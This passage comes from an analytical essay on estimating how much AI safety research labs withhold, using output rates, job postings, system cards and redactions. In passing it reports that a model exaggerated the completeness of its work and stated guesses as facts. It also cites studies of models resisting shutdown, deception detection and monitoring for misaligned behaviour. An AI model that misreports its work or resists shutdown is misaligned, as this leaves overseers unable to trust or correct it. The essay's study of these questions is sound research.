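Other differences between labs and outside groups affect r in both directions. A nonprofit needs papers to win grants and attract staff, whereas a lab researcher can succeed by improving a product's safeguards. Lab staff would then write fewer papers than the benchmark predicts even if the lab withheld nothing, and u would be too high. But labs also have more computing power and access to unreleased models, which may let their researchers finish more work. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

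The labs' own publications give a lower limit. Researchers cannot publish more than they finish, so r must be at least P/N. For 2025, the two lists of safety papers from the Future of Life Institute and Arb Research, combined with McAleese's headcounts, give these minimum rates:

| Lab | FTEs (McAleese) | Papers in the two lists | Minimum r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 20 and 21 | 0.50 and 0.53 |
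| Google DeepMind | 30 | 9 and 14 | 0.30 and 0.47 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 9 and 13 | 0.60 and 0.87 |

These lower limits hold only if the papers and the staff cover the same kind of research. They are also partly circular, because McAleese used publications to set the headcounts. If the true headcounts are twice as high, every limit falls by half. Still, the limits suggest that an output rate of 0.1 would be too low for this kind of work.

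The same numbers show how easily the method can go wrong. At r = 0.8, OpenAI's 15 researchers should finish 12 papers a year. The Future of Life Institute's nine papers then give an unpublished share of 25 percent, and Arb Research's 13 give minus 8 percent. If N is 200, the expected output is 160 papers and u rises above 90 percent with either list. This result is meaningless because the lists cover far fewer topics than the 200 staff do.

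### The example lab

The example lab published 60 safety papers in the year. Here is what the formula gives for several headcounts and output rates (all numbers for this lab are illustrative):

| Safety headcount (N) | u if r = 0.3 | u if r = 0.5 | u if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100% | −20% | 25% |
| 200 | 0% | 40% | 63% |
| 400 | 50% | 70% | 81% |

With 100 staff and an output rate of 0.8, the expected output is 80 papers and u is 25 percent, close to the true share of 20 percent (15 of 75 papers). A natural interpretation of the difference is that a typical outside group would have written five more papers from the lab's 45 other projects, which never became papers.

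With 400 staff at the same rate, the expected output is 320 papers and u is 81 percent. The two headcounts differ by a factor of four, slightly less than the gap between McAleese's and Olson's tallies. An outsider who knew P and r exactly but could not choose between those tallies therefore could not tell whether a lab like this one withholds a quarter or four fifths of its research.

At a rate of 0.3, 100 staff should finish 30 papers, and u is minus 100 percent. A negative share is impossible, so at least one input must be wrong. The output rate may be too low, the headcount may leave out people who write papers, or P may include papers that outsiders led. If P is right, N × r must be at least 60, so 100 staff need an output rate of at least 0.6, and a rate of 0.3 requires at least 200 staff. Anyone using the method should work out this limit first and discard the combinations of N and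 r that fall below it, though the remaining combinations could still be wrong.

Chance also matters if r comes from one small group. If the 0.8 comes from ten researchers who published eight papers last year, that count can vary by about three from year to year, so the group's long-run rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.1. For 100 staff at the example lab, u would then range from minus 20 percent to 45 percent. Pooling several groups over several years would reduce this error, but it would not fix a poor choice of groups.

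### Staff who write no papers

The formula counts everyone in N as a full-time researcher, but a safety department can spend most of its time running filters, reviewing abuse reports and answering regulators, none of which produces publishable research. If safety staff spend only a fraction f of their time on research, the expected output is N × f × r. At the example lab, 400 safety staff who spend a quarter of their time on research are equivalent to 100 full-time researchers, which lowers u from 81 to 25 percent when r is 0.8.

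It can be hard to decide whether a task counts as research. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved over the past year from a long-term study of how models work to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now puts considerable effort into finding out why Claude has misbehaved, including in cybersecurity incidents. Some of these investigations have led to public reports, but others may end in internal ones. If T includes investigations, the internal reports are unpublished research and should raise u. If T excludes them, the time spent on investigations should be subtracted from N. Counting the people in N but leaving their investigations out of P would make the team seem more secretive only because its work had changed.

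### Author teams and outside coauthors

The output rate, r, is measured in papers per researcher, which is easily confused with the number of papers that carry a researcher's name. If a safety researcher's web page lists four papers from the past year, and each had five authors from the same group, that group finished 0.8 papers per person. Using r = 4 instead would give the example lab an expected output of 400 papers from 100 staff and an unpublished share of 85 percent.

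The estimate also depends on the size of projects. A study that occupies ten people for half a year takes five researcher-years, so a lab that does only studies of this size will finish 0.2 papers per researcher a year. With 100 researchers it would publish 20 papers a year, and someone who expected 0.8 per researcher would conclude that 75 percent of its research was missing even if it had published everything. The benchmark should therefore come from groups whose projects are similar in size to the lab's, but few outside groups have the staff or computing power for the largest ones.

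Outside coauthors have the opposite effect, because they help the lab publish papers without adding to N. Suppose the example lab's own staff did two thirds of the work on its 60 papers and a fifth of the work on the 35 papers that outsiders led. The staff then did 40 papers' worth of work on the first group and seven on the second, or 47 in total. With an expected output of 80, u rises from 25 to 41 percent. This correction is right only if r is also calculated by dividing the credit for each benchmark paper among its authors' organisations. Since outside groups collaborate too, dividing the credit would lower r and cancel some of the increase in u.

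### Growth and AI tools

For a growing lab, N should be the average headcount over the year. If a lab grows as fast as Anthropic did in 2025 and 2026, its average is a little under two thirds of its year-end headcount. If the example lab grew at that pace and ended the year with 400 safety staff, its average was about 254. At a rate of 0.8, the expected output is 203 papers, so u is 70 percent instead of 81. Even 70 percent is probably too high, because new researchers need months to finish a first paper.

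AI tools can raise the output rate r, so a value measured a few years ago may now be too low. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Anthropic was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. Individual employees produced more after adopting new AI tools, so the increase did not come only from hiring better people.

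The number of research papers may not have increased as much as the amount of code. Wilmers and colleagues identified human attention as the bottleneck, and calculated that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Someone also has to choose a paper's question, check the results and get approval to publish. But if r at the example lab doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 while its 100 staff still published 60 papers, u would be 63 percent, and an outsider using the old rate would still estimate 25 percent. Measuring r at outside groups in the same year helps avoid this error, although the labs may have better models than those groups can use.

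An outsider without a good value for the output rate, r, can still estimate how a lab's openness changes if r stays the same, because the published share is then proportional to P/N. For example, if a lab doubles its safety staff but publishes the same number of papers, its published share halves.

The Future of Life Institute counted 20 Anthropic papers on extreme risks in 2025 and eight from January to May 2026, or about 1.6 a month in both periods. If the company grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 1,600 employees in 2025 and 3,100 in the first five months of 2026. If its safety staff had grown in proportion and r had stayed the same, its published share would have fallen by about half. But safety staff probably grew more slowly than the whole company, many of the new researchers had not yet had time to finish a paper, and eight papers are too few to establish a trend.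 If better tools raised r, however, the published share would have fallen further. These figures are weak evidence that Anthropic now publishes a smaller share of this research than it did in 2025.

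## Reading job postings and organisation charts

Unlike a headcount, however accurate, job postings give an idea of what safety staff work on, because a lab that wants to hire a researcher has to describe the work. Organisation charts add the names of teams and the people who run them. An outsider can use both to list the safety topics a lab has staff for, check which have led to publications, and look more closely at the others.

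Postings also contain some direct evidence about publishing. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* is for a job on a new team that studies how future AI systems might pursue the wrong goals. The duties include publishing "influential internal or external papers", so OpenAI apparently expected some of the team's papers to stay inside the company. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* includes a duty to publish "when results advance the broader science of alignment", which some results presumably won't do. None of the five duties in OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* concerns publishing. That team may still publish, but its posting gives no reason to expect a paper from every project.

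### What Epoch AI inferred from job postings

The fullest example of the technique is a study of product plans by Epoch AI. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, collected the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Fifteen of OpenAI's roles were for a consumer device. One involved imaging systems for a battery-powered portable product, another running AI models on the device, and a third mentioned custom chips. They inferred that OpenAI was building something like a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip. They also inferred from nine robotics roles at DeepMind that it was developing a humanoid robot with dexterous hands.

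Research made up 12 percent of the open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. The study has no category for safety, so these figures can't show what share of the roles were in safety. The number of research roles is also small. OpenAI had about 50 of any kind, out of roughly 700 open roles, a total inferred from its 21 chip roles being 3 percent of its listings.

Denain and Hutcheson warned that a posting shows whom a company wants to hire, not who already works there. A team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. A single listing could lead to ten hires, one, or none. They found postings most useful for spotting new ventures, because with an existing product it is hard to tell whether a role extends an old feature or builds something new. The same is probably true of roles on established safety teams.

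*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a follow-up on six Chinese companies, was able to check some of its inferences against financial reports. It found that Z.ai's commercial roles were mostly in sales to businesses, while MiniMax's were mostly in marketing. Consistent with this, Z.ai earned 73.7 percent of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own infrastructure, and MiniMax earned about 70 percent from consumer products. That is encouraging for the technique, but safety research has no equivalent of a revenue statement to check against. The study also shows that postings reveal little about quantities. A ByteDance role that requires Nvidia's programming tools is good evidence that ByteDance uses Nvidia chips, but it does not show how many.

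Anyone adapting the method to safety would first need a definition of a safety research role and a consistent way to apply it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did this for a wider category in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*. It defined AI development jobs as those that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to building AI systems, then ran a classifier over American postings from January 2010 to February 2026. A safety version would have to separate research from enforcement work and ordinary computer security. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an analysis of postings at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, put AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering in one category, so its safety figures are of little use here. The safety version would also have to compare the roles with publications, which Denain and Hutcheson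 had no reason to do.

### From postings to a list of teams

The first step is to save the labs' job pages every week or two, because postings disappear and their dates are unreliable. One copy of OpenAI's Pretraining Safety posting dates from 31 October 2025. In June 2026 another job board showed the same role as "reposted 6 hours ago", so someone who first looked then would have thought it was new. By August a third board had marked it closed, with no indication of whether OpenAI had hired anyone. The closed copy has October's pay range rather than the lower one from June, so perhaps only the older version had closed. It is better to copy postings directly from each employer's hiring system, as AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) did for 69 roles at eight safety organisations.

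For each posting, the outsider records the team's name, its department, the projects it mentions and the date it first appeared. A role advertised in two cities should count once. In their map of Chinese jobs, Wu and colleagues counted a posting that listed N cities as 1/N of a posting in each city.

The team names then go into a single list, along with teams known from other sources, since some teams never advertise. In the analysis of 708 roles, OpenAI had ten named research teams but only seven research postings, and its Alignment team had none. Arb Research's 2025 review helps to fill such gaps. It lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic and names the heads of most of them, which makes it close to a public organisation chart. Charts in the press tend to cover only senior people, and they go out of date quickly. The Information published a chart of the people running Anthropic when the company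 had 300 employees, up from 85 at the start of that year, and it now has more than 5,000.

The last steps are to match each team to its publications and to flag any team that has published nothing after a set period. Eighteen months seems reasonable, allowing a few months to hire people and about a year to finish a project and write it up. The Pretraining Safety team existed by the end of October 2025 at the latest, so the earliest date to flag it would be the end of April 2027. A shorter period would flag many teams that haven't finished anything yet, while a longer one would mean that more teams had changed their names or members before the check.

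### One posting, project by project

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. OpenAI's Pretraining Safety team tries to make models safer at that stage instead of relying on corrections afterwards. Four of the five duties in the team's job posting are research projects, and the fifth is coordination with other safety teams. A brief search for OpenAI publications on the four projects found one good match.

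| Project in the posting | Matching OpenAI publication |
|---|---|
| Predicting and measuring unsafe behaviour in early-stage models | None found |
| Choosing training data that reduces later risks | A blog post on mid-training |
| Designing models whose abilities are easier to control | None found |
| Adding safety-oriented training objectives and tests to pretraining | None found |

The matching paper is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the final tuning, and the Pretraining Safety team's aims include "targeted pretraining and mid-training interventions". The paper follows up a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who found that training on synthetic documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse, and that documents about well-aligned AI might have the opposite effect. But *Researcher, Alignment Training*, a posting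 for a different group at OpenAI, also covers pretraining and mid-training. The match is therefore good evidence that OpenAI has published on the topic, but much weaker evidence that the Pretraining Safety team has.

A paper can also match a posting's topic but come from a different organisation. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that starting safety training after 20 to 60 percent of pretraining often gave the safest results under standard text generation. Its subject is very close to the posting's, but it belongs in OpenAI's count only if OpenAI staff led it, which can't be determined from the topic. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a way to confine dangerous knowledge to modules that can be switched off. This fits the third project in the table, but it is evidence of what Anthropic publishes, not of what OpenAI publishes.

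The estimated unpublished share depends on how OpenAI divided up the text of the job advertisement. It is 75 percent if we count the four projects, three of which are unmatched, but 80 percent if we count all five duties and 67 percent if we count the team's three stated aims. A more thorough search might also find more matches. The amount of research behind each unmatched project is unknown too, so OpenAI may have finished no studies of unsafe behaviour in early-stage models, or it may have finished ten.

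### One team, by its authors

Author lists are usually better than topics for matching a whole team to its publications. Arb Research's entry for Google DeepMind lists seven safety teams and 14 publications. One title, on negative results with a tool for finding concepts inside a model, includes the name of the lab's interpretability team. That paper's first author, Lewis Smith, also wrote a paper with Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda on the difficulty of testing deception detectors. Nanda is first author of two more of the publications and wrote another with Senthooran Rajamanoharan on why models sometimes resist being shut down. These shared authors link five of the 14 publications to the interpretability team. Sorting by topic would probably have put the shutdown study under DeepMind's Loss of Control team.

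Tracing a team through a chain of co-authors assumes that people who write together work on the same team, which is often wrong at a lab where teams collaborate. The chain should stop after a step or two, or it will eventually include most of the safety staff.

None of the 14 titles mentions causal incentives or automated alignment research, the subjects of two other DeepMind teams. This is weak evidence of secrecy, because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, presents the publications as "some outputs", and shortens many author lists to the first author. The next step would be to identify the members of both teams and search for their papers.

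Searching for a team's papers only by its head's name works badly. Arb Research lists Chris Olah as the head of Anthropic's interpretability team, but the two listed items on circuit tracing, a method for following a model's internal steps, have other first authors, so a search for Olah as first author would miss both. Jack Lindsey is listed as the head of a separate "Model Psychiatry" team but later wrote the interpretability team's update on its priorities, so Lindsey's papers could belong to either team.

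OpenAI's job postings are harder still to match to publications, because the publications often don't identify a team. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained models on realistic scenarios and found broad improvements in aligned behaviour. The announcement lists eight authors but no teams. Other work is published under the company's name alone. The job posting *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* describes a team that turns real failures of AI agents into new tests, and *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts how OpenAI did this after a long-running model misbehaved during internal use. The posting and the publication match well, but only by topic.

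### False alarms and missed work

A reorganisation can make a team seem to have stopped publishing when its members are publishing under another name. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reported that OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under a new vice-president in July 2026. The disputed report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team came a few weeks later. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the team's former head now works on the implications of AI that improves itself. A 15 October copy of OpenAI's job posting *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* still describes a Preparedness team hiring for that subject. This fits OpenAI's denial, although companies often leave old text in job postings. An outsider who trusted the original report would close the team's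 entry in July and start a new one for the same work, which would also restart the 18-month clock. It is safer to follow the people and treat a renamed team as a continuation of the old one.

Labs also write postings to attract applicants, so postings tend to describe ambitions along with work in progress. The self-improvement posting lists seven focus areas, described as only a subset, including ways to verify that countries or companies are keeping to future AI safety agreements. If the outsider counted each area as a project, this one posting would add seven topics, some of which the lab may never have started. The flag should therefore depend on stronger evidence that work took place, such as several postings over a long period or a staff member who mentions the project.

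Many safety roles involve no research. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 Anthropic openings for preventing misuse of its models, among them an enforcement analyst for radiological and nuclear harms. A spokesperson said that the titles name the exact harm to recruit the right candidates. Someone could mistake such a title for a research topic and wrongly conclude that a team of analysts was leaving its research unpublished. The duties are a better guide. The agent safety role, for example, includes forming hypotheses and training models, which is clearly research even though the results may go straight into a product.

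New teams also cause false alarms, so the waiting period starts when a team is first sighted. That date can still be too late or too early, since a team may have worked for years before it advertised or advertised for months before it had any members.

The opposite error is to miss unpublished work altogether. A lab can leave a sensitive project out of its postings or fill the role through personal contacts. Denain and Hutcheson noticed a similar gap in job postings for data labelling. xAI had 27 open roles, while the other labs, which also depend on human labellers, outsourced the work or hired less visibly.

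A larger gap is that the method overlooks any team with at least one publication, however much other work the team keeps internal. In *Announcing*, a post about the launch of OpenAI's alignment blog, a member of the company's Alignment team recalled joining and finding more safety research at the company than expected, much of which had no suitable place to be published. Members of that team had published papers, so a check for teams with no publications would not have flagged it.

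### The example lab

Suppose an outsider applies the method to the example lab, which finished 100 safety projects in the year and published 60 papers from 40 of them. (All numbers for this lab are illustrative.) The outsider identifies 12 safety teams from job postings and author lists, and finds no publications for three of them. One of the three reviews abuse reports and does no research. Another was renamed, and its papers came out under its old name. The third has finished ten projects on detecting deception and published nothing about them.

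The outsider now has good reason to ask the lab about deception research, and an outside researcher planning a similar study would want to know the answer. But three of the 12 teams are silent, and that 25 percent doesn't help estimate the lab's unpublished share, which is 20 percent of papers and 60 percent of projects. It is close to the figure for papers only by coincidence. The rightly flagged team has only ten of the lab's 60 unpublished projects, and the other 50 belong to teams that passed the check.

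The flag also doesn't set a minimum for the unpublished share. Setting one requires knowing that some unpublished work exists, and from outside, a team with ten finished but unpublished projects looks the same as a team that has finished none. Postings and organisation charts can suggest where unpublished research may be, but they give little basis for a percentage.

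## Finding references to unreleased results in system cards

A system card can sometimes show that a lab finished a project, which a job posting cannot. Labs release system cards with their models to describe tests, behaviour and safeguards. To justify a release, a lab has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable, and some of its best evidence may come from tests, tools or training methods that it has not described anywhere else. The lab can leave out the details, but its argument would be weaker if it didn't mention the evidence at all.

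Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, mentions internal measures of how fast the company's research is going but leaves most of them unpublished. Anthropic used them to help assess the model against the threshold for automating AI research in its safety policy. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. Anthropic used to rely partly on automated tests of research ability, but it did not run them this time because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It relied instead on its staff's daily use of the model, an index of the model's general ability and the internal measures, which according to the card showed no sustained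 doubling of the pace of research because of AI.

### A procedure that two readers can repeat

Two readers work through the same cards separately, using the same written rules:

1. Collect every system card, addendum and separate safety report that the lab released in the period, and save a dated copy of each version.
2. Mark every passage that refers to work by the lab without presenting it in full. Useful search terms include "internal evaluation", "forthcoming", "sensitive", "redacted" and "not shared here".
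3. Record the page, the claim, the evidence (a method, a number, an example or nothing) and any citation.
4. Merge passages about the same study, and set aside routine tests and other organisations' work.
5. Search for a public account up to a fixed date, and keep a list of the searches.
6. Label each item as published, partly described or mentioned only.

As before, an item counts as published only if outsiders can read enough to check the work or build on it. If they can read some of the method or findings, but not enough to do either, the item is "partly described". If they know little more than that it exists, it is "mentioned only". Both categories count as unpublished.

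Collecting the cards takes some care because labs organise them differently. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda alongside full cards, and a new model may get only an addendum. Google DeepMind puts the full results of its safety evaluations in separate reports and summarises them in its model cards, so a reader needs both.

Cards also change after release. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April, and the next day corrected its account of an outside group's findings to match the latest version of that group's report. It released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and rewrote the description of one set of safeguards within two days. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that OpenAI's safety page lost several links to system cards between 19 August and 5 September, but the page gained a "Load more" button at the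 same time, so the links may have moved behind it.

Search terms match many irrelevant passages. In the September card, "unpublished" describes genetic sequences that a partner company, Dyno Therapeutics, had kept private so that models could not have been trained on them. This makes the test more reliable, but Anthropic did publish the test's results, in the card. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it promised to publish some results "in the coming months", but these were about a small scientific model that Mythos 5 had trained, which is not safety research. A lab can also refer to internal work without using any of the search terms, so the readers have to read the whole card.

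To look for a published account of a result, readers can start with the system card's citations, then check the lab's risk reports, research pages and team blogs. For instance, Anthropic (2025) named the blogs of its Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science team as places it shares "some" of its findings on emerging risks. Readers can also search for descriptions of the work as well as its internal name, since a lab may rename a project when it publishes.

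Items should be counted by study, not by sentence or model. For example, Anthropic's index of general ability is one item with three mentions. It appears in the company's April and September cards, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the November card, has a section on it. If a card only repeats an old result, the item belongs to the card that first reported it. When it is unclear whether two mentions refer to the same study, it is better to merge them, because splitting one study into several inflates the count. Merging may make the count too low, however, since a phrase like "internal measures" could cover anywhere from two to twenty studies.

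A routine test, which applies an existing method to a new model, should count as research only if the lab developed the method or used it to answer a new question. For example, METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. Without this rule, counting each unreleased score as an unpublished result could add a hundred or more items for a single model.

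The readers should measure how well they agree on which passages to mark separately from how well they agree on labels. For marking, a suitable measure is the number of passages that both marked divided by the number that either marked. Agreement over every sentence in the card would be close to 100 percent even for careless readers, because very few sentences contain a reference. For labels, they can use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

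κ = (A − C)/(1 − C)

A is the share of items both readers gave the same label. C is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each used each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

### Anthropic's card of September 2026

Anthropic explains in the autonomy section (pages 33 to 42) why Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold for automating AI research. Applying the procedure to those ten pages gives five items.

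| Item | Pages | What the public can read | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | 35, 38, 42 | The conclusion and a brief discussion in the August risk report | Partly described |
| Cases in which the model fell short of human researchers | 35–36 | The main types of error, but no cases | Partly described |
| CoBench, a test on real internal problems | 36–37 | The task, the grading and the scores | Published |
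| Anthropic's index of general ability | 34–35, 38–39, 42 | The method and the combined score | Partly described |
| An undisclosed source that METR used | 40 | That it exists and what METR used it for | Mentioned only |

The measures of research speed are the clearest case of unpublished research. Anthropic calls many of these measures sensitive and redacted them from the public version of its August 2026 risk report. METR's October assessment did not provide them either, because Anthropic redacted parts of it too.

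The collection of shortcomings is also a kind of study. Anthropic gathered cases from its staff's real work with Mythos 5.1 and looked for patterns. It found that the model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored important instructions. The largest cluster of related problems involved the model destroying its own work. But Anthropic quoted no cases and didn't say how many it gathered, so an outsider can't tell whether the patterns come from 20 cases or 2,000.

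CoBench is harder to label. A model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date, and has to find the root cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than the slightly older Claude Opus 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent. Nobody outside the company can rerun the test, because the problems are private. However, the card describes the method and gives the scores, and the August risk report has a fuller account, so another company could build a similar test from its own records. That is enough to label it "published", although a second reader might reasonably choose "partly described".

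The index combines many benchmark results into one number. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 158.20 to 169.00. The April card explains the method, but the autonomy section does not list the internal results behind the score. Some definitions of safety would exclude this item because the index measures ability, but Anthropic used the index to judge a risk, which is a fair reason to keep the item.

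METR wrote in a footnote to its findings that it had used additional information that it was "not able to disclose at this time". This information does not belong in the count because the footnote does not identify its source, which might not be Anthropic's research.

These ten pages mention three unpublished items that are clearly Anthropic's, and no full account of any of them is known to have appeared by December 2026. That could change, since Anthropic expects to publish more observations on automating research in its risk reports and elsewhere.

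For comparison, the entry on page 46 for ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, takes a minute to check. It cites a paper by two outside researchers and links to a longer discussion by Anthropic, so the item is published and the benchmark was made outside Anthropic.

The card also helps outsiders find silent teams. It describes METR's interview with a member of Anthropic's "AI R&D Intel team", a name they can add to the list compiled from job postings.

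### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has two such references close together in its numbered summary. One is to a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, Sol. The sentence reporting this result doesn't give the number of flags or define "more serious". It links to another source, so the study is at least partly described, but a reader would have to check whether that source fills those gaps before calling the study published.

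The other reference is in the fourth point, which also appears in OpenAI's system card for the model. OpenAI had begun monitoring Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers used it with tools, and wrote that the system "parallels our internal setup". OpenAI doesn't describe the internal setup in this passage. The setup is infrastructure, so it shouldn't count as a research result, but anything OpenAI learned from running it should. Some of that is already public, since OpenAI's post on long-horizon models described a case of misbehaviour during internal use.

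The opening page of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) has no references to unreleased research. It says model cards provide "essential information", so the separate safety reports are a better place to look. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind said it drew on expert surveys and its own experts' judgement, as well as public literature and case studies, to choose which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to consider. It also discussed estimating the harm from each scenario, but warned that such estimates were highly uncertain.

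The passage, under the heading "Threat modeling", does not give the survey questions, the number of experts or any of the estimates. The surveys and estimates served the same analysis, so they count as one item, which is only mentioned. No full account is known to have appeared by December 2026. DeepMind may have a good reason not to publish one, because a ranking of attacks by expected harm could help an attacker.

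These passages yield three unpublished items for Anthropic, one for DeepMind, and one or none for OpenAI, depending on the linked source. The Anthropic passage is ten pages long and addresses a question that the company can answer only with internal evidence, while the others are a few paragraphs each, so these counts don't suggest that Anthropic is the most secretive of the three.

### Longer cards yield more references

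Even a search of complete cards would find more references to unreleased results from labs that explain more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven companies had reported about their models' ability to help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations of Claude 4 Opus in detail, over 16 pages of its system card. The institute rated Google DeepMind's detail on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderate and found no reported evaluations for DeepSeek's R1. A search for unpublished work on this topic could find several items at Anthropic but would find none at DeepSeek.

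A lab's count of references to unreleased results can rise because the lab has become more open, as Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 shows. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had released the model without a card. A week earlier, a spokesperson had said that the company had carried out internal evaluations before the release and that a report was "forthcoming". The count was still zero, because there were no cards for the model to search. A week after the Fortune article, Google promised reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon", in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). That disclosure raised the count to one.

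Some models never get their own system card. In 2025, OpenAI said it was not releasing a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", as Fortune reported. This method would miss any internal safety research on that model unless OpenAI mentioned it elsewhere.

The bias can be large enough to reverse a ranking of labs. Suppose an open lab has 20 unpublished results and mentions 45 percent of them in its cards, while a secretive lab has 200 and mentions 1 percent. The search would find nine results at the open lab and two at the secretive one. Dividing by the number of pages doesn't correct the bias, because a lab could halve its rate by adding a hundred pages of coding benchmarks.

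The fraction of the studies a lab mentions that are unpublished is a somewhat better measure, since a longer card adds to both the numerator and the denominator. But it still depends on what the lab chooses to mention, and it isn't an estimate of the unpublished share of all the lab's safety research.

### Research that never reaches a card

System cards cover work relevant to a release, so they omit most exploratory research. A new theory of how models form goals may be important, but a lab has no reason to cite it in a release decision if it produced no test or safeguard. The tests also vary from card to card. Anthropic may skip expensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, for models that do not advance the capability frontier.

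Failed research is probably missing too, with some exceptions. In the September card, Anthropic said it planned to retire a test of whether models can design DNA that evades the screening used by gene synthesis companies, because it had come to doubt that a good score meant the DNA would work. Readers learned about this failure because the test had appeared in earlier cards. If a test had failed during development, Anthropic would have had little reason to mention it.

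Outsiders know little about how labs decide what goes into a system card. OpenAI wrote in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a statement on its safety practices, that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves the decision to OpenAI.

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and might have been expected to say more about this after leaving the company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he was responsible for the safety reports behind 12 launches and wrote in *The Atlantic* in October that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company "has thrived by trial and error".

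These criticisms of OpenAI's pace and culture aren't evidence of how it chose what to include in the reports. But they make it more plausible that some studies are missing because nobody had time to write them up, so a gap in a card is weak evidence that a lab meant to hide something.

### The example lab

Suppose two readers apply the procedure to every card the example lab released in the year. (All numbers for this lab are illustrative.) One reader marks 60 passages, the other marks 52, and 48 of these are marked by both. Together they mark 64 different passages, with an overlap of 75 percent (48/64). The double-search calculation used for published papers gives an estimated total of 65 (60 × 52/48), so the readers have probably missed about one.

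The 64 passages merge into 38 items. Seventeen are routine tests and three are other organisations' work, which leaves 18. Both readers label eight of these as published and seven as unpublished, and they disagree about three, so they agree on 83 percent. One reader chose "published" ten times and the other nine times, so they would agree on half the items by chance, and kappa is (0.83 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or about 0.67. That is decent agreement, but the three disputed items could still change the result noticeably. After rereading the passages, the readers decide that two of the three are unpublished. The final count is nine unpublished results, of which six are partly described and three are only mentioned.

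One of the nine is a method for detecting deception, which the lab used to check a model before release. An outsider had already learned from job postings that the lab had a deception team with no publications, but couldn't tell whether the team had finished anything. The system card shows that it finished at least one project. The team also completed nine other projects that outsiders still can't see.

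The nine results also set a floor for the unpublished share, u. If K is the number of unpublished results known to exist, the total T must be at least P + K, and so:

u ≥ K/(P + K)

With 60 published papers and nine unpublished results, u is at least 9/69, or 13 percent. The true share is 20 percent of papers. This floor assumes that each of the nine results would fill a paper, which is rarely clear from a card. If we count single findings instead, the lab's papers contain 160, so the floor is only 9/169, or 5 percent, while the true share is 68 percent.

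The floor depends on which references count as research and on how much the lab includes in its cards. If two of the nine references turned out to be routine tests, the floor would drop to 7/67, or 10 percent. If the lab had written shorter cards that left out four of the nine, the floor would be 5/65, or 8 percent, even though the lab would have published no more of its research and told the public less about it.

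## Measuring redactions and using outside assessors' reports

When a lab shortens a system card, outsiders can't see what it cut. A marked redaction at least shows that the lab withheld a passage, but not what the passage contained, which could be a whole study, one number or the name of a supplier. An outside evaluator with access to a lab's internal staff, documents or systems (an embedded assessor) can find out by comparing the internal version with the public one. METR has published several such comparisons, mostly of Anthropic's documents.

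### What to count

The simplest measure is the number of redacted passages. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 assesses the danger that the model will contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own. METR (2026) reviewed a version of the report with five passages that the public version lacks. That count is exact, but it doesn't show how much research the passages describe.

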